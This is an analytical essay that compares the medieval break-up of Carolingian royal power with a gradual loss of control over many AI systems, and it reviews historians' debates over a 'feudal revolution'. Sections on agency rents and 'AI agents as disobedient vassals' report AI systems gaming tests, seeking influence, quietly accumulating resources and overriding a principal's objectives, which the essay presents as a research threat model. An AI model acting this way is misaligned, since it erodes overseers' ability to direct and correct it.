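# Feudal fragmentation in medieval Europe as a precedent for losing central control over many AI systems

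## The comparison and the terms it needs

Around 800, one family, the Carolingians, ruled most of western Europe. Two centuries later the same lands still had kings, but in much of what is now France a king could not count on raising troops, collecting dues or enforcing a judgment more than a few days' ride from his own estates. Local lords did those things, largely for their own benefit. "Fragmentation" here means that practical control passes from a centre to many local holders whom the centre cannot command. Some people who study advanced AI worry about a similar outcome, in which so many companies, states and private owners control powerful systems that nobody could direct or stop all of those systems. The medieval break-up is a natural precedent to consider because it was long, is well studied and eventually reversed.

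The strongest version of the comparison starts with a Carolingian king who had more territory than he could staff. Coin was scarce and taxation weak, so he could not pay his soldiers and officials in money. He gave them land and offices instead, which they could use to raise more soldiers. Each grant secured service now but left the recipient a little better able to refuse it later. To punish a man who refused, the king needed troops from others who held land on much the same terms and had little wish to see such land taken back. A long series of these grants, each sensible when it was made, was enough to weaken the king's control without anyone plotting against him.

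In this comparison, AI takes the place of land. A government that cannot build the best systems buys them from companies that can. A developer that wants people to use its models gives them access or copies. Each handover gets useful work done but leaves someone with a capability that may be hard to take back. If the parallel holds, central control over AI could gradually disappear without a coup, a machine rebellion or even a decision that looked bad at the time.

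Pope Leo III crowned the Frankish king Charlemagne emperor in 800. In 843 three of Charlemagne's grandsons divided the empire by treaty at Verdun. A later heir, Charles the Fat, briefly reunited it in the 880s, but his nobles deposed him in 887, he died in January 888, and nobody reunited the whole empire again. In the western kingdom, power passed to dukes and counts and then, in many regions around the year 1000, to the lords of single castles. The French kings regained control slowly. By about 1200 Philip II was winning back real command of his kingdom, and in 1204 he took Normandy.

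The king claimed authority over the whole kingdom. A count was his officer in one district, where he held court, collected revenue and led the fighting men. In principle, the king could grant the office and take it away. A vassal was a free man who had sworn loyalty and service, usually armed service, to a lord in return for protection and upkeep. Kings and counts both had vassals, and a count was often a vassal himself. The upkeep could be a benefice (later called a fief), which was land or its income granted in return for service. At first, the grantor could in principle take it back. A castellan was the lord of a castle who commanded and taxed the surrounding district, sometimes without a grant from a king. Historians still disagree about whether these arrangements ever formed a system that should be called "feudalism".

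### Who holds AI in late 2026

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and can also alter it, for instance by training away restraints its maker put in. It therefore matters where the file is kept.

A hosted model's weights stay on computers that the provider controls, and users reach the model over the internet. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's flagship GPT models work this way. The provider can watch how people use the model, change its behaviour, refuse a customer or shut the model down. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and the developer has no practical control over downloaded copies. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *All Watched Over* (2026), observes that the United States leads at the frontier but is falling behind on open weights, while closed models face growing restrictions.

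Either sort of model can drive an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) describes agents that navigate the internet on their own and work as personal assistants and "virtual coworkers". If an agent runs on a hosted model, both the provider and the user can cut it off. If it runs on downloaded weights, the user or the machine's owner has to stop it. All agents need compute, the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Ownership of compute is far more concentrated than possession of weights.

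"The centre" can therefore mean either a developer or a government. A developer is the centre for the models it hosts, and controls them more tightly than any Carolingian ruler controlled a county, but it is no longer the centre for any copy of a model once it releases the weights. A government claims authority over everybody, including developers, but mostly has to exercise it through them. It may have very little control over a developer that has perfect control of its own systems.

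### Two opposite meanings of AI feudalism

The word "feudalism" already appears often in writing about technology, usually as a complaint that too few people hold power. *The Neofeudalising Tendency of Communicative Capitalism* quotes a 2013 warning about technology companies: "These are feudal lords, and we are their vassals, peasants, and serfs". The economist Yanis Varoufakis later popularised the label "techno-feudalism", which the critic Evgeny Morozov first embraced and then rejected. *Latent-surrealism* (2026), a study of AI-made art, applies Varoufakis's idea to generative AI. Companies train models on decades of material that people shared freely online, offer a free or limited version until users depend on it, and then charge. *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a forum by Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025), treats technology owners such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos as quasi-sovereigns who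 use cloud computing and satellites to get around states.

All of that describes concentration, with a few lords and many dependants. The worry about losing control over many AI systems is about the opposite, many holders of power and no effective centre. Both descriptions can fit the same facts, because a castellan in the year 1000 was a local monopolist to his peasants but only one of many separate powers to the king. In practice, the two meanings differ in how many lords there are and whether anyone above them can make them obey. A king can bargain with each of five great dukes, but he mostly can't do so with the holders of several thousand castles.

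The most carefully developed analogy falls awkwardly between the two. Brad Littlejohn's *Over-Mighty Subjects* (American Affairs, 2021) compares the big technology companies to the magnates of fifteenth-century England and describes four stages in the magnates' rise. First, a weak crown gives great wealth to men who promise service. They use it to gather dependants. Then they begin to exercise sovereign powers in their own territory, partly because the crown now relies on them for security. Finally, they choose the king. The Earl of Warwick, who helped put Edward IV on the throne in 1461 and briefly restored his rival Henry VI in 1470, had gone through all four stages.

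Littlejohn takes the diagnosis from Sir John Fortescue, a chief justice who lived through the collapse and advised Edward to keep the land and reward service in cash where possible. This explains well how grants can ruin a grantor. But Warwick was trying to capture a working central state, and the break-up of the Carolingian world left much less to capture. The modern half of the analogy also concerns concentration rather than dispersal. *The Rise of Techno-feudalism* (2026), Littlejohn's later work on the subject, reports that the five largest technology companies have grown from 16 to 27.5 percent of the American stock market's value since the first essay.

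It is hard to find an extended argument that AI will bring fragmentation that is also tested against the Carolingian record. The closest work is the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by Samuel Hammond. Hammond sees liberal democracy as precariously balanced between a state that restores order through pervasive surveillance and "state collapse and political fragmentation", with a "quasi-medieval social order" further in that direction.

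Hammond argues that the cost of monitoring and bargaining sets the size and reach of governments. AI makes monitoring and bargaining much cheaper. Private organisations can adopt it quickly, and can impose conditions on members and customers that a constitutional government may not impose on citizens, so the state loses power to them. The third essay projects this into a "techno-feudalist timeline". In it, regulators fall behind, commercial disputes move from overloaded courts to private AI arbitration, and the US government hands more and more of its work to contractors. By the 2040s, America is a failed state apart from an "archipelago of micro-jurisdictions".

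This is thin evidence, and Hammond offers it as informed speculation. The main example is New York's taxi trade, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 to about 10 percent in five years as ride-hailing apps took over. That moved authority from a public commission to a couple of very large platforms, so the example supports the concentration story at least as well as the fragmentation story.

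The history is loose too. Hammond says Europe's fragmented kingdoms consolidated around the time of the printing revolution, but the French crown had begun to recover some two and a half centuries before Gutenberg. His timeline also assumes that the largest AI models turn out to be "eminently controllable", and this assumption deserves more attention than the dates. In his story, government loses control to people whose AI systems obey them. A rich private city switches on a superintelligence only at the end, when nobody is left who can stop it.

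*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) frames the idea in terms borrowed from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who place free societies in a "narrow corridor" between a despotic Leviathan, a state strong enough to crush society, and an absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect rights. AI at the level of a skilled human expert could push a society towards either one. It could let a state watch everyone in real time, or it could spread to individuals and groups until they overwhelm the state's authority. Bullock and colleagues do not claim to know which effect will be stronger. *AI World Order* (2025) likewise describes AI as centralising and decentralising power at once. *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, in The New Atlantis, argues more narrowly that cheap AI-guided drones loosen a government's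 hold on its territory by letting small groups in places like Yemen strike distant infrastructure.

None of these works examines the parts of the medieval process to see which apply to AI. They do establish that fragmentation is a serious possibility that people have raised, and that it would most likely harm the state.

### Losing control of what, and to whom

"Loss of control", like "feudalism", needs a careful definition. In AI safety, the phrase usually means that people lose control of AI systems. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) review the existing definitions in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and find that most describe human oversight failing to constrain an AI system, without first explaining what control is. They define control in terms of people's aims, as the ability "to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals".

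Control requires several things at once. Whoever is in control must be able to choose and revise goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The people or subsystems doing the work must have goals that fit well enough with those of the level above them.

Two consequences of this definition fit the medieval case closely. First, control is relative to who holds it and at what level. Around the year 1000, the king of France had lost control of Anjou, but its count still controlled it. Second, people can lose control without AI gaining any, since disruption alone may be enough to stop them from achieving their goals. Here, loss of control means that those meant to direct or stop AI systems can no longer do so. It is always worth asking whether other people or the AI systems themselves have escaped control.

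A centre can also lose control while keeping all its territory. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) takes its precedent from Ming China, where the emperor approved what others had drafted. An official who overrides an AI system's advice and turns out wrong takes the whole blame, while one who follows it and turns out wrong can point to the system. Officials therefore approve what the system advises, and they gradually lose the capacity to refuse even though they keep the right to. This is a form of the gradual disempowerment that some researchers fear for humanity at large. A French king in the year 1000 had roughly the opposite problem, because he could form his own judgments but lacked the means to impose them.

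With that settled, there are three plausible ways to hand out the medieval parts, and they lead to different disasters.

**Companies and states as lords.** In this version of the comparison, AI stands for the lords' land and soldiers. The centre is a government or, when the lords are states, an international authority that would like to bind them. Littlejohn draws the comparison this way, using a 2026 dispute as the main example. Anthropic wanted its military contracts to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous killing. The Pentagon insisted that it alone should decide, within the law, how to use the model, and the government then moved to bar agencies and contractors from dealing with the company. According to Littlejohn, the government soon had to go back to Anthropic because it needed the models. Littlejohn attributes this reversal to the pace of the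 technology rather than to the courts, which issued divided rulings while the litigation continued. Still, few kings in the year 1000 could have threatened a great vassal with anything like the government's ban.

In this version of the comparison, the failure is political. Holders of AI systems ignore the central authority, settle disputes among themselves and make the rules in their own domains, while the systems do exactly what their holders want. Better technical alignment, meaning AI that more reliably follows its operator's intentions, would not prevent this. It might well make things worse, since a lord with perfectly loyal soldiers is harder to subdue than one whose soldiers might desert.

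**Cloud owners as lords.** In this version, the land is compute. Everyone who runs a large model holds compute from a cloud owner, as a vassal held land from a lord. This includes a company that trained its own model but rents the machines. Near the end of Hammond's timeline, private infrastructure providers have replaced governments in granting permission to deploy new AI systems. A person who has downloaded open weights no longer depends on the developer but still depends on a cloud owner for compute.

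Here the danger is that a small group of owners could set terms for everybody else and evict them, or threaten to. That brings the comparison back towards feudalism as concentration. Barak thinks concentration may be the default path, because more capable AI has so far needed ever bigger data centres. Concentration also makes central control look easier to recover than it was for medieval kings, because a government that could command a few dozen sites would control a great deal of AI capacity.

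**AI agents as disobedient vassals.** In this version of the comparison, the AI systems are the vassals who received land and stopped turning up for service. The centre is the developer or user who gave the instructions, and the failure is what AI safety researchers usually mean by loss of control. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) explains the problem in economic terms. A training reward, like a contract, cannot be written to cover every case, so the resulting system very effectively pursues a goal that its designer cannot identify with certainty.

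*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) predicts that many such agents together would, by default, be in something like a state of nature. It proposes that they pool some of their power in a common "AI Leviathan" strong enough to restrain any one of them, much as a medieval king might have tried to restrain unruly barons. This would also create new risks, including collusion and the concentration of power.

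The three ways of casting the roles can all be true at once, which is partly why loose claims about AI feudalism are so hard to test. A government might lose control of a company that depends on a cloud owner and cannot fully direct its own agents, and each of these three problems would need a different remedy.

### Do cleverer agents take more?

The third casting has produced a real argument, which is based on the economics of delegation. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who in the original theory is a person. Because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can often keep more than it would otherwise cost to hire him. Economists call the extra an agency rent. A steward who pads the accounts collects one, as does a count who forwards less revenue than he should.

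In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, which describes a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. Machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints, but much less good at pursuing what people actually want. As society relies on it, the measures and the real aims diverge. Companies end up manipulating customers, and police reduce complaints while leaving a false sense of security. Some systems may also seek influence for its own sake and game whatever tests people set for them. Human control over "levers of power" becomes less and less effective. The end could come gradually, or many automated systems could fail at once, leaving society unable to recover.

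The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this is an agency problem, and that the very large literature on such problems gives no support for an apocalypse. Agency problems are harder when more of the agent's information and actions are hidden, when results are noisy, and when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. Hanson says the literature contains no finding that smarter agents make these problems worse, all else equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still produce only modest rents. One would expect those rents to grow roughly in proportion to the business.

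In a hypothetical example, a steward produces 100 a year and keeps 10 because his lord cannot check the books. If the estate doubles, the steward produces 200 and keeps 20. The lord's income rises from 90 to 180, so he has no reason to regret the arrangement. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom. He suspects the child would do better, not worse, with cleverer advisers.

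Medieval and later history would count against Hanson only if it showed that rulers fell more often when their servants were more capable than they were. Examples of deposed child kings don't show this. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector took the throne in 1483 as Richard III, and he was never seen again, but advisers and generals also overthrew many adult kings.

Christiano's own, better answer to the example was that the child may lose out when the king next door acquires much smarter advisers. Competition between the kingdoms then becomes too complicated for the child to follow, and the child has to defer more and more to their own advisers. Christiano also pointed out that the standard models assume a principal as smart as the agent. If the principal is slower, the gap should behave much like hidden information, which everyone agrees is costly. Hanson countered that a few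 models pair a limited principal with a fully rational agent, and that the agent's rents in them do not become enormous.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson then reviewed the economics literature and concluded that it settles less than Hanson had supposed. After an extensive search that included asking contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that a court will enforce the contract and that the principal knows every action the agent can take. The second assumption excludes a system that does terrible harm in a way its designers never imagined, so the absence of such a case from the models is not evidence that it cannot happen.

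Their more interesting point, which Christiano accepted when they asked him, is that his story doesn't depend on enormous rents. Ordinary rents would be enough, provided the AI systems kept them. If the steward saves his 20 a year, after thirty years he has 600, more than three times what the estate yields his lord annually, and no model of stewardship covers what he does with it. People might likewise be richer than ever in absolute terms and still have lost most of their influence over the future. How fast that could happen depends on the size of the rents, which Carlier and Davidson leave open. Harder tasks and weaker monitoring would raise them, while competition among AI systems, which are easy to copy, would lower them.

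Hanson replied that anyone can complain that a theory's conclusions depend on its assumptions. That is fair, and those who think AI should be an unusual kind of agent do need to show why. But Carlier and Davidson have the stronger argument about what the existing models can show, because a literature that rarely covers agents who outthink their principals can offer little reassurance about them. Direct evidence was scarce at the time. A comment under Hanson's post quotes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. The experiment shows that the conflict can arise but provides little evidence about how it scales.

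The medieval record can help with only part of this. Counts and castellans were no cleverer than the kings they stopped obeying, so their independence doesn't show what a superhuman agent would do. The record is relevant to slow accumulation, because families that held land for three generations used the income to pay for walls and armed men that made the land hard to take back. It is also relevant to enforcement. The textbook model has a court outside the bargain, but a Carolingian king who wanted judgment against a great vassal had to seek it in an assembly of other great vassals.

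## How royal power broke up, and what historians dispute

The usual story of the break-up begins with a family quarrel. When the emperor Louis the Pious, Charlemagne's son, died in June 840, his three sons could not agree on their shares of the empire. Each needed an army from the counts and other great landowners, who could now choose which king to support.

Nithard, a cousin of the three brothers, fought for the youngest, Charles the Bald, and wrote a history of the war while it was still going on. He wrote that the eldest, Lothar, at once sent messengers through the Frankish lands. They promised that everyone could keep the benefices Louis had granted and would get more, and they threatened waverers with death. In 842 Charles married the niece of Adalard, a magnate with a large following, and Nithard thought he did it to win those followers. Nithard's complaint is partisan, because he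 was hostile to Adalard and accused him of teaching the old emperor to give away public revenues for private use, but it is hard to doubt that the brothers competed for supporters.

After the treaty of 843, a noble who disliked his own king could still turn to a neighbouring king. In 858 some of Charles's magnates invited his brother Louis the German to take the kingdom. Charles's army deserted him, and he did not drive Louis out until the following January. This risk made kings cautious about dismissing counts. Counts stayed longer in one district, bought land and married there, and their sons increasingly followed them in office.

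In 888 the western nobles passed over the Carolingians, whose obvious candidate was a child, and chose Odo, the count who had defended Paris against the Vikings. For a century the crown passed back and forth between Odo's relatives and the Carolingians, until Hugh Capet, a grandson of Odo's brother, took it for his own family in 987. In each contest, the rivals gave away more crown land to reward supporters. Meanwhile the most successful counts each gained several counties and ruled them as principalities, such as Flanders, Burgundy and Aquitaine.

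Royal command could end quietly. In 985 an army from Muslim Córdoba sacked Barcelona, then at the far southern edge of the French kingdom. Its count, Borrell, appealed north for help but received none. Hugh Capet later offered an army if Borrell would first come and confirm his loyalty, but neither man made the journey. The counts of Barcelona stopped answering to the French crown, though scribes in the county kept dating documents by the reigns of French kings until 1180.

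Twenty-odd dukes and counts divided the king's powers among themselves. Chris Wickham explains in *The ‘feudal revolution’ and the origins of Italian city communes* (2014) that the most influential modern account places the real change a century later, when most of these princes lost their own territories to the lords of castles. That account is based on a single district of Burgundy.

### The Mâconnais, about 980 to 1030

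The Mâconnais is the region around Mâcon, on the river Saône. Medievalists know it well because the monks of Cluny, a few miles from the city, kept thousands of charters recording gifts, sales, exchanges and settlements. The cathedral at Mâcon kept its own collection. The French historian Georges Duby worked through both for a study published in 1953.

In Duby's reading, the count of Mâcon held a public court in the city through most of the tenth century. The leading landowners sat with him, free men brought their disputes, and the court ruled for one side or the other. Around 1000 the lords of the castles, or castellans, stopped coming. By about 1030 most of the men who sat with the count were his own dependants, and a monastery in dispute with a castellan could expect little from suing him there. Monks and castellans negotiated compromises instead, usually through arbitrators.

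Castellans took power from the counts, as the counts had taken it from the king. Many castles had begun as public fortresses, and the men who held them for the count, or their sons, came to hold them for themselves. A lord could judge and tax everybody within reach of his castle. He took payments for justice and protection and demanded labour on the walls and lodging for his men, even from peasants who rented their land from someone else or owned it outright. Historians call this banal lordship, from the *bannum* or ban, the right to command that had once belonged to the king. The churchmen who wrote the charters called the new demands "bad customs".

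Suppose a peasant family owned a few fields outright near such a castle. In 970 it owed the castle's lord no dues as a tenant, and could in principle take a grievance against him to the count. In 1030 it still owned the fields, but it paid the lord for protection, worked on his ditch and took its grievances to a court where he was the judge. The power to command the family had passed to the lord, though no king or count had granted away its land.

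The new lords also needed fighting men, and the Latin word *miles*, meaning soldier and later knight, spread through the charters from the 970s. These men came from minor branches of noble families, the count's own following and the richer peasantry. Wickham contrasts the castellans, who each had one small territory and had to press its villagers hard for income, with Charlemagne's aristocrats, who each owned dozens of estates and had no need to supervise villagers closely.

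Duby concluded that the collapse of the empire around 900 had made little difference to most people, because the counts governed much as before. He placed the break later, when the counties collapsed too. Other historians found similar changes in Catalonia and elsewhere, and in 1980 Jean-Pierre Poly and Éric Bournazel combined the regional studies into a general account. This became the "feudal revolution" thesis, which holds that public authority in France collapsed into private lordship within a few decades around the year 1000.

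If Duby was right about the sequence, fragmentation can stop at one level for several generations before it resumes at the next. The equivalent for AI would be a government that could no longer direct developers who still controlled their own models. A medieval observer at that stage might reasonably have expected a few strong principalities to result. That would have been wrong in the Mâconnais but roughly right in Normandy and Flanders, where the princes kept much firmer control of their castles.

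### A system the lawyers made

This history can be told without the word "feudalism", and many historians would prefer to drop it. Elizabeth Brown argued in a 1974 article that the word had too many meanings to explain anything. The economist Mark Koyama summarises her argument in Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*. Whether the Normans brought feudalism to England in 1066 or found it already there depends entirely on the definition, so no document can settle the question. The Belgian historian François-Louis Ganshof saw feudalism as chiefly a legal arrangement for raising soldiers, while Marxists saw it as a stage of economic history, defined by what lords took from peasants. Writers have applied the label to twelfth-century Germany, Tsarist Russia and Japan before 1868, which have almost nothing in common.

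Brown also objected to treating feudalism as a thing with a will of its own, and as a goal that medieval people were trying to achieve and some countries achieved better than others. Koyama accepts these points but doubts that they still apply. He argues that social scientists in 2025 don't rank kingdoms by their feudal purity, and that a writer who defines the word and keeps to that definition may use it. That seems fair, but Brown's argument still rules out predicting that the technology industry will behave as feudal Europe did just because someone calls it feudal. Such a prediction needs a mechanism that works in both cases.

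Susan Reynolds went further in *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994). She went through the published records of France, Italy, Germany and England to see whether people at the time described their property as textbooks do, as a chain of fiefs running from the king through his vassals to vassals of their own. According to Cheyette and Hyams in *Two Reviews of Susan Reynolds*, she found that the Latin word for a fief seldom referred to a nobleman's land before about 1200, and that the word for a vassal was rare in France and Germany from the tenth century to the twelfth. She also found that nobles and free men did fight for kings, but that before the twelfth century they did not generally owe that service in return for a fief.

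The feudal system described in textbooks came from lawyers. In 1037 the emperor Conrad II issued rules to settle a quarrel between the archbishop of Milan and the laymen who held land from his church. Scholars in Lombardy argued over these rules, and in the early twelfth century someone collected their discussions in a work that became known as the *Libri Feudorum*, the books of fiefs. Near the beginning is a short, speculative history in which lords could at first take fiefs back at will, then granted them for life, and finally let them pass to heirs. French jurists of the sixteenth century took this speculation as fact and fitted their own country's past to it, and later historians inherited the framework.

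This matters for the comparison with AI, which depends on that sequence, from grants the giver could take back to grants he couldn't. Anyone who uses the sequence needs to show it in the records of particular kings and counts, because the general account began as a conjecture by Italian lawyers.

Fredric Cheyette, one of the two reviewers, admired the book but thought Reynolds had read some of its evidence too quickly. In 1114 the holder of the castle of Pignan, in the south of France, gave it to the lord of Montpellier as outright property, received it back as a fief and swore loyalty. The lord's wife paid the holder forty shillings "for his love". Later members of his family gave the castle again. Under Roman law this makes no sense, since nobody can give away what he has already given. Cheyette suggested that the families cared less about who owned the castle than about repeating the ceremony,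 which renewed the bond between them in each generation. On this reading, loyalty tied to land was real, but a contract alone did not sustain it, so people had to keep renewing it.

He also thought Reynolds separated government from property too sharply. Scribes in the eleventh and twelfth centuries listed the right to hang thieves alongside vineyards and castles, as things a family could sell, mortgage or give to a daughter. This matters more for a precedent than the vocabulary of fiefs does, because it means powers of government had become private assets.

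Reynolds rejects the idea of a tidy chain of contracts running from king to knight, but her argument does not imply that kings kept their power. In Paul Hyams's summary, her own explanation of how the law of fiefs arose starts from the disintegration of Carolingian central power in the tenth and eleventh centuries.

### Violence and the records of it

In the same year Thomas Bisson, an American historian of France and Catalonia, published "The 'Feudal Revolution'" in *Past and Present*, defending the idea of a sharp and violent break around 1000. In a later essay for Rorotoko he still defends the thesis, but he replaces the concept of "feudalism", which he considers discredited, with lordship.

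Bisson explains the violence as a pursuit of status. A man with a castle and a few knights was not yet a noble, and wanted to be one. If he did not force others to submit, a neighbour would soon force him. So he dominated the peasants around him, took what he could and made a show of it. Bisson relies heavily on complaints from peasants and from churches that had lost crops and tenants to castle lords. In his view, government, meaning the use of power for a public purpose, hardly existed until rulers built it in the later twelfth century to deal with the disorder.

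Dominique Barthélemy, Duby's former doctoral student, had already attacked the whole thesis in 1992. Philippe Buc (2019) recalls that some people presented Barthélemy's work as an attempt to murder his academic father. *The Serf, the Knight, and the Historian* (Barthélemy 2009), the fullest version of his argument in English, argues that change was slow and piecemeal.

He first disputed that the ninth century had been peaceful, as the theory of a feudal revolution assumes. Carolingian kings repeatedly issued decrees against powerful men who oppressed the poor. As Lorenzo Tabarrini reports in *The ‘Feudal Revolution’ After All?* (2020), Barthélemy asked whether the so-called public institutions had ever prevented such oppression. Much evidence supports his doubt. Carolingian counts were the king's own officers, yet they behaved much like the castellans of 1030. They made peasants build unneeded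 fortifications, collected war taxes in peacetime and fined people on invented grounds.

Barthélemy also argued that a change in how documents were written could look like a change in society. Ninth-century charters follow fixed formulas and present an orderly society in which everyone consents, but in the eleventh century monks began to write looser, wordier records that included the quarrels. In a hypothetical archive with a hundred charters from the 950s in the old style and a hundred from the 1030s in the new one, thirty of the later documents might mention a lord's violence and none of the earlier ones. A historian who simply counted them would find a wave of violence, when perhaps only what monks thought worth recording had changed. Barthélemy called this a feudal "revelation", in which the new style of writing exposed practices of lordship that already existed. He argued that changes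 in vocabulary can mislead in the same way. The spread of the word *miles* does not prove that a new class of warriors had appeared, since the Carolingian elite also fought on horseback, and the sources rarely allow anyone to prove that free peasant landowners disappeared.

Stephen White, an American historian, re-examined the courts at Mâcon that Duby had studied. Duby had contrasted tenth-century judgments with eleventh-century compromises. White and other historians of medieval disputes found much the same mixture of pressure, bargaining and settlement in both periods, despite very different rhetoric. White concluded from this that historians should expect change in such societies to be tentative and should distrust turning points in general.

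Historians who defend the idea of a real change have conceded some points about violence. Cheyette (2003), in *Some reflections on violence, reconciliation and the “feudal revolution”*, observed that violence was more an assumption behind Duby's argument than a major topic of it. Wickham accepts that not all the new lords were as violent as some historians have said. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a peasant near Mâcon was more likely to be beaten in 1030 than in 930, because the people who recorded beatings had changed how they recorded them.

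Wickham thinks something else changed, and his argument holds up fairly well against the objection about documents. Strong men had always bullied their neighbours. Under the Carolingians this was illegal, even when nobody stopped it, and the victim could appeal to a standard that the king upheld. After 1000, 1050 or 1100, depending on the region, the bullying became law. The lord's demands were now customary rights, he judged disputes about them in his own court, and no higher court would call them an abuse. Wickham had worked on land disputes himself and could see the difference. White's finding that people went on settling quarrels by bargaining in much the same way does not quite answer Wickham's argument, which is about what a lord could claim as a right.

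### Lordships that grew out of royal reform

By the 2000s both sides were repeating the same arguments. In *Reframing the Feudal Revolution* (2013), Charles West attributed this to the fact that almost everyone in the debate specialised in the eleventh century. They used the Carolingians only as a backdrop, either as a proper state that later collapsed or as a sham that had never worked. West instead started with the Carolingians, studying the country between the rivers Marne and Moselle, in what is now north-eastern France and its borderlands, from about 800 to about 1100.

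West found that the kings' reforms had been real. Charlemagne and his successors turned informal local gatherings into regular courts under a count. They regulated what people owed, supervised bishops and sometimes even village priests, and tried to give every powerful man a defined position with a title and duties. They meant to control these men, but one effect of the reforms was to define their power more clearly and give it official recognition.

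The kings then lost control of this region for reasons that had little to do with lordship. In 869 its own king, Lothar II, died without an heir his uncles would accept, and part of it passed to Charles the Bald, whose main interests lay elsewhere. After Charles the Fat was deposed in 887, rulers and magnates from outside the old heartland became the leading political figures. Kings gave royal estates to aristocrats, who never returned them. By then the local elite had courts, titles and recognised rights, and no longer thought it needed a king to uphold them.

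The last step came much later, in the 1060s, when documents in the region first began to treat the right to command, with its justice, dues and military service, as a distinct thing attached to land. Lords could buy and sell this right, and they went to court over it. This timing fits poorly with Duby's account, in which castellans seized royal powers as royal authority collapsed, because the collapse was by then well over a century old. The evidence also fits poorly with Barthélemy's account. If banal lordship had always existed and new documents merely revealed it, we would expect earlier quarrels over who owned it, and there are none. West argues that lords finished what the kings had begun by putting the rough, informal domination that had always existed into the clear legal form that the reformers had taught everyone to use.

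Wickham accepts much of this for the Frankish lands, but he thinks reform also failed to reach far enough down, while West stresses that it succeeded too well. He argues that ninth-century emperors and great nobles paid little systematic attention to how power worked inside villages. This was dangerous because politics depended on land, and anyone who organised those local relations could take control of them.

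Wickham's main evidence comes from Italy, a useful check because the same Carolingian institutions lasted much longer there. At Pisa the public assembly met to judge cases, usually in the presence of the marquis or marchioness, until about 1080. Then the emperor Henry IV and Pope Gregory VII went to war. Each declared the other deposed, rival bishops competed for the same cities, and the kingdom of Italy broke up. Around 1100 the peasants of Casciavola, near Pisa, complained that all power had lost its strength and justice had died in their land. Within a couple of generations, lords in the countryside had turned scattered rights into compact territories, and the leading citizens of Pisa, Genoa and Milan had turned informal meetings into city governments.

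Wickham argues that people in both countries replaced a failed upper level of authority by making their local arrangements formal. In Italy, a self-governing city could fill that gap instead of a castle.

Tabarrini objects that West leaves too little room for economics. As farming grew more productive, lords had more to compete for and more reason to define exactly who was owed which dues. They also had more reason to invest. A lord had little reason to build a stone castle on an estate or work its peasants harder while a ruler could still take the estate back, but he did both once he felt secure. On this view, rights of command became property because they had become worth fighting over, regardless of what the Carolingians had intended.

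### The debate in the 2020s

The argument over whether there was a feudal revolution stopped in the early 2000s because people were tired of it, but it has since resumed. *After the Feudal Revolution* (Haack, Grabowsky and Patzold 2025) collects papers from two workshops at Tübingen that brought together many of the scholars now working on the question. According to the introduction, nobody can say whether a revolution happened, because the answer depends on what one means by the word and where one looks. It also reports, as a mild surprise, that a simple count of chapters would probably favour those who believe in a fundamental change. Scholars trained in Germany tend to reject the term "revolution", while the others find it useful as long as it has a specific meaning.

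Historians who believe there was a turning point have changed their view of when it came, however. Tabarrini concludes that the years around 1000 no longer count as the turning point for western Europe as a whole, and several of the contributors Haack and colleagues gathered look instead to about 1100, when a number of slower changes came together. Royal control could also recover after it weakened, as it did at the twin abbeys of Stavelot and Malmedy in the Ardennes. Kings stopped confirming the abbeys' documents in 915, and local families took over much of the abbeys' land. Later in the century the Ottonian kings of Germany got some of it back and stopped the monks from granting out more. Royal protection then lasted until the 1190s.

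In the traditional story, as Alice Rio describes it in her introduction to the *Past and Present* discussion *Lordship in the Later Middle Ages* (2025), the new order was a disaster for nearly everyone except the lords. She notes that historians still debate both how new that order was and how much harm it did.

### What is left to use as a precedent

Few of these historians would deny that tenth-century kings of West Francia could not command their princes, that kings had given away land they never recovered, or that by about 1100 local lords in much of the old empire held powers of justice and taxation as family property. The view that the fief drove these changes no longer stands, and neither does any confident claim that life suddenly became more violent. Historians still dispute how fast the change happened and what caused it, and the answers make a large difference to what one should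 expect of AI.

If Duby was right about the speed, a central authority can look sound until twenty or thirty years before it fails, and the warning sign is that important people stop coming to court. A government trying to control AI would then watch for the first large developer to refuse to submit its models for testing without being penalised. If the change was slow, there may never be such a moment, and official records will be a poor guide because people keep using the old forms long after they have lost their force, as the scribes of Barcelona did. Someone would then have to check, one by one, which holders of powerful systems could refuse an order today.

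Barthélemy's point about documents also applies to AI. Reported AI incidents might be rising because people are losing control of more systems, or because companies and journalists now record incidents they used to ignore. Researchers cannot tell which by counting reports unless the rules for reporting stay the same.

West's account most challenges the hope of preventing fragmentation by regulating early. Suppose a government licenses ten AI developers, makes each responsible for policing its own users, and spells out what each may decide without asking. Control improves at first. But if the government later weakens or splits, the ten firms have staff who enforce rules, a public used to obeying them, and well-defined powers they can defend in court or sell. The regulations would have set the boundaries of what each firm could then rule like a lordship. Wickham's reservation suggests keeping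 the government's own inspectors and courts in direct contact with users instead, so that the firms never become the only authority users meet. The medieval evidence doesn't settle which danger is greater, and a regulator could run into both.

The Italian comparison suggests that delegation alone may not be enough to break up central power. Italy had counts, grants of land and, by 1100, at least as many castles as France, yet its public courts kept working until an emperor and a pope divided the highest authority between them. In West Francia, too, royal power began to break up when three brothers needed the same supporters. A single government that delegates a great deal to AI companies may therefore keep its authority for a long time. That changes if rival governments, or rival factions within one, start to compete for the support of the same few companies, because each company can then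 play the rivals off against each other, as Charles the Bald's magnates did in 858.

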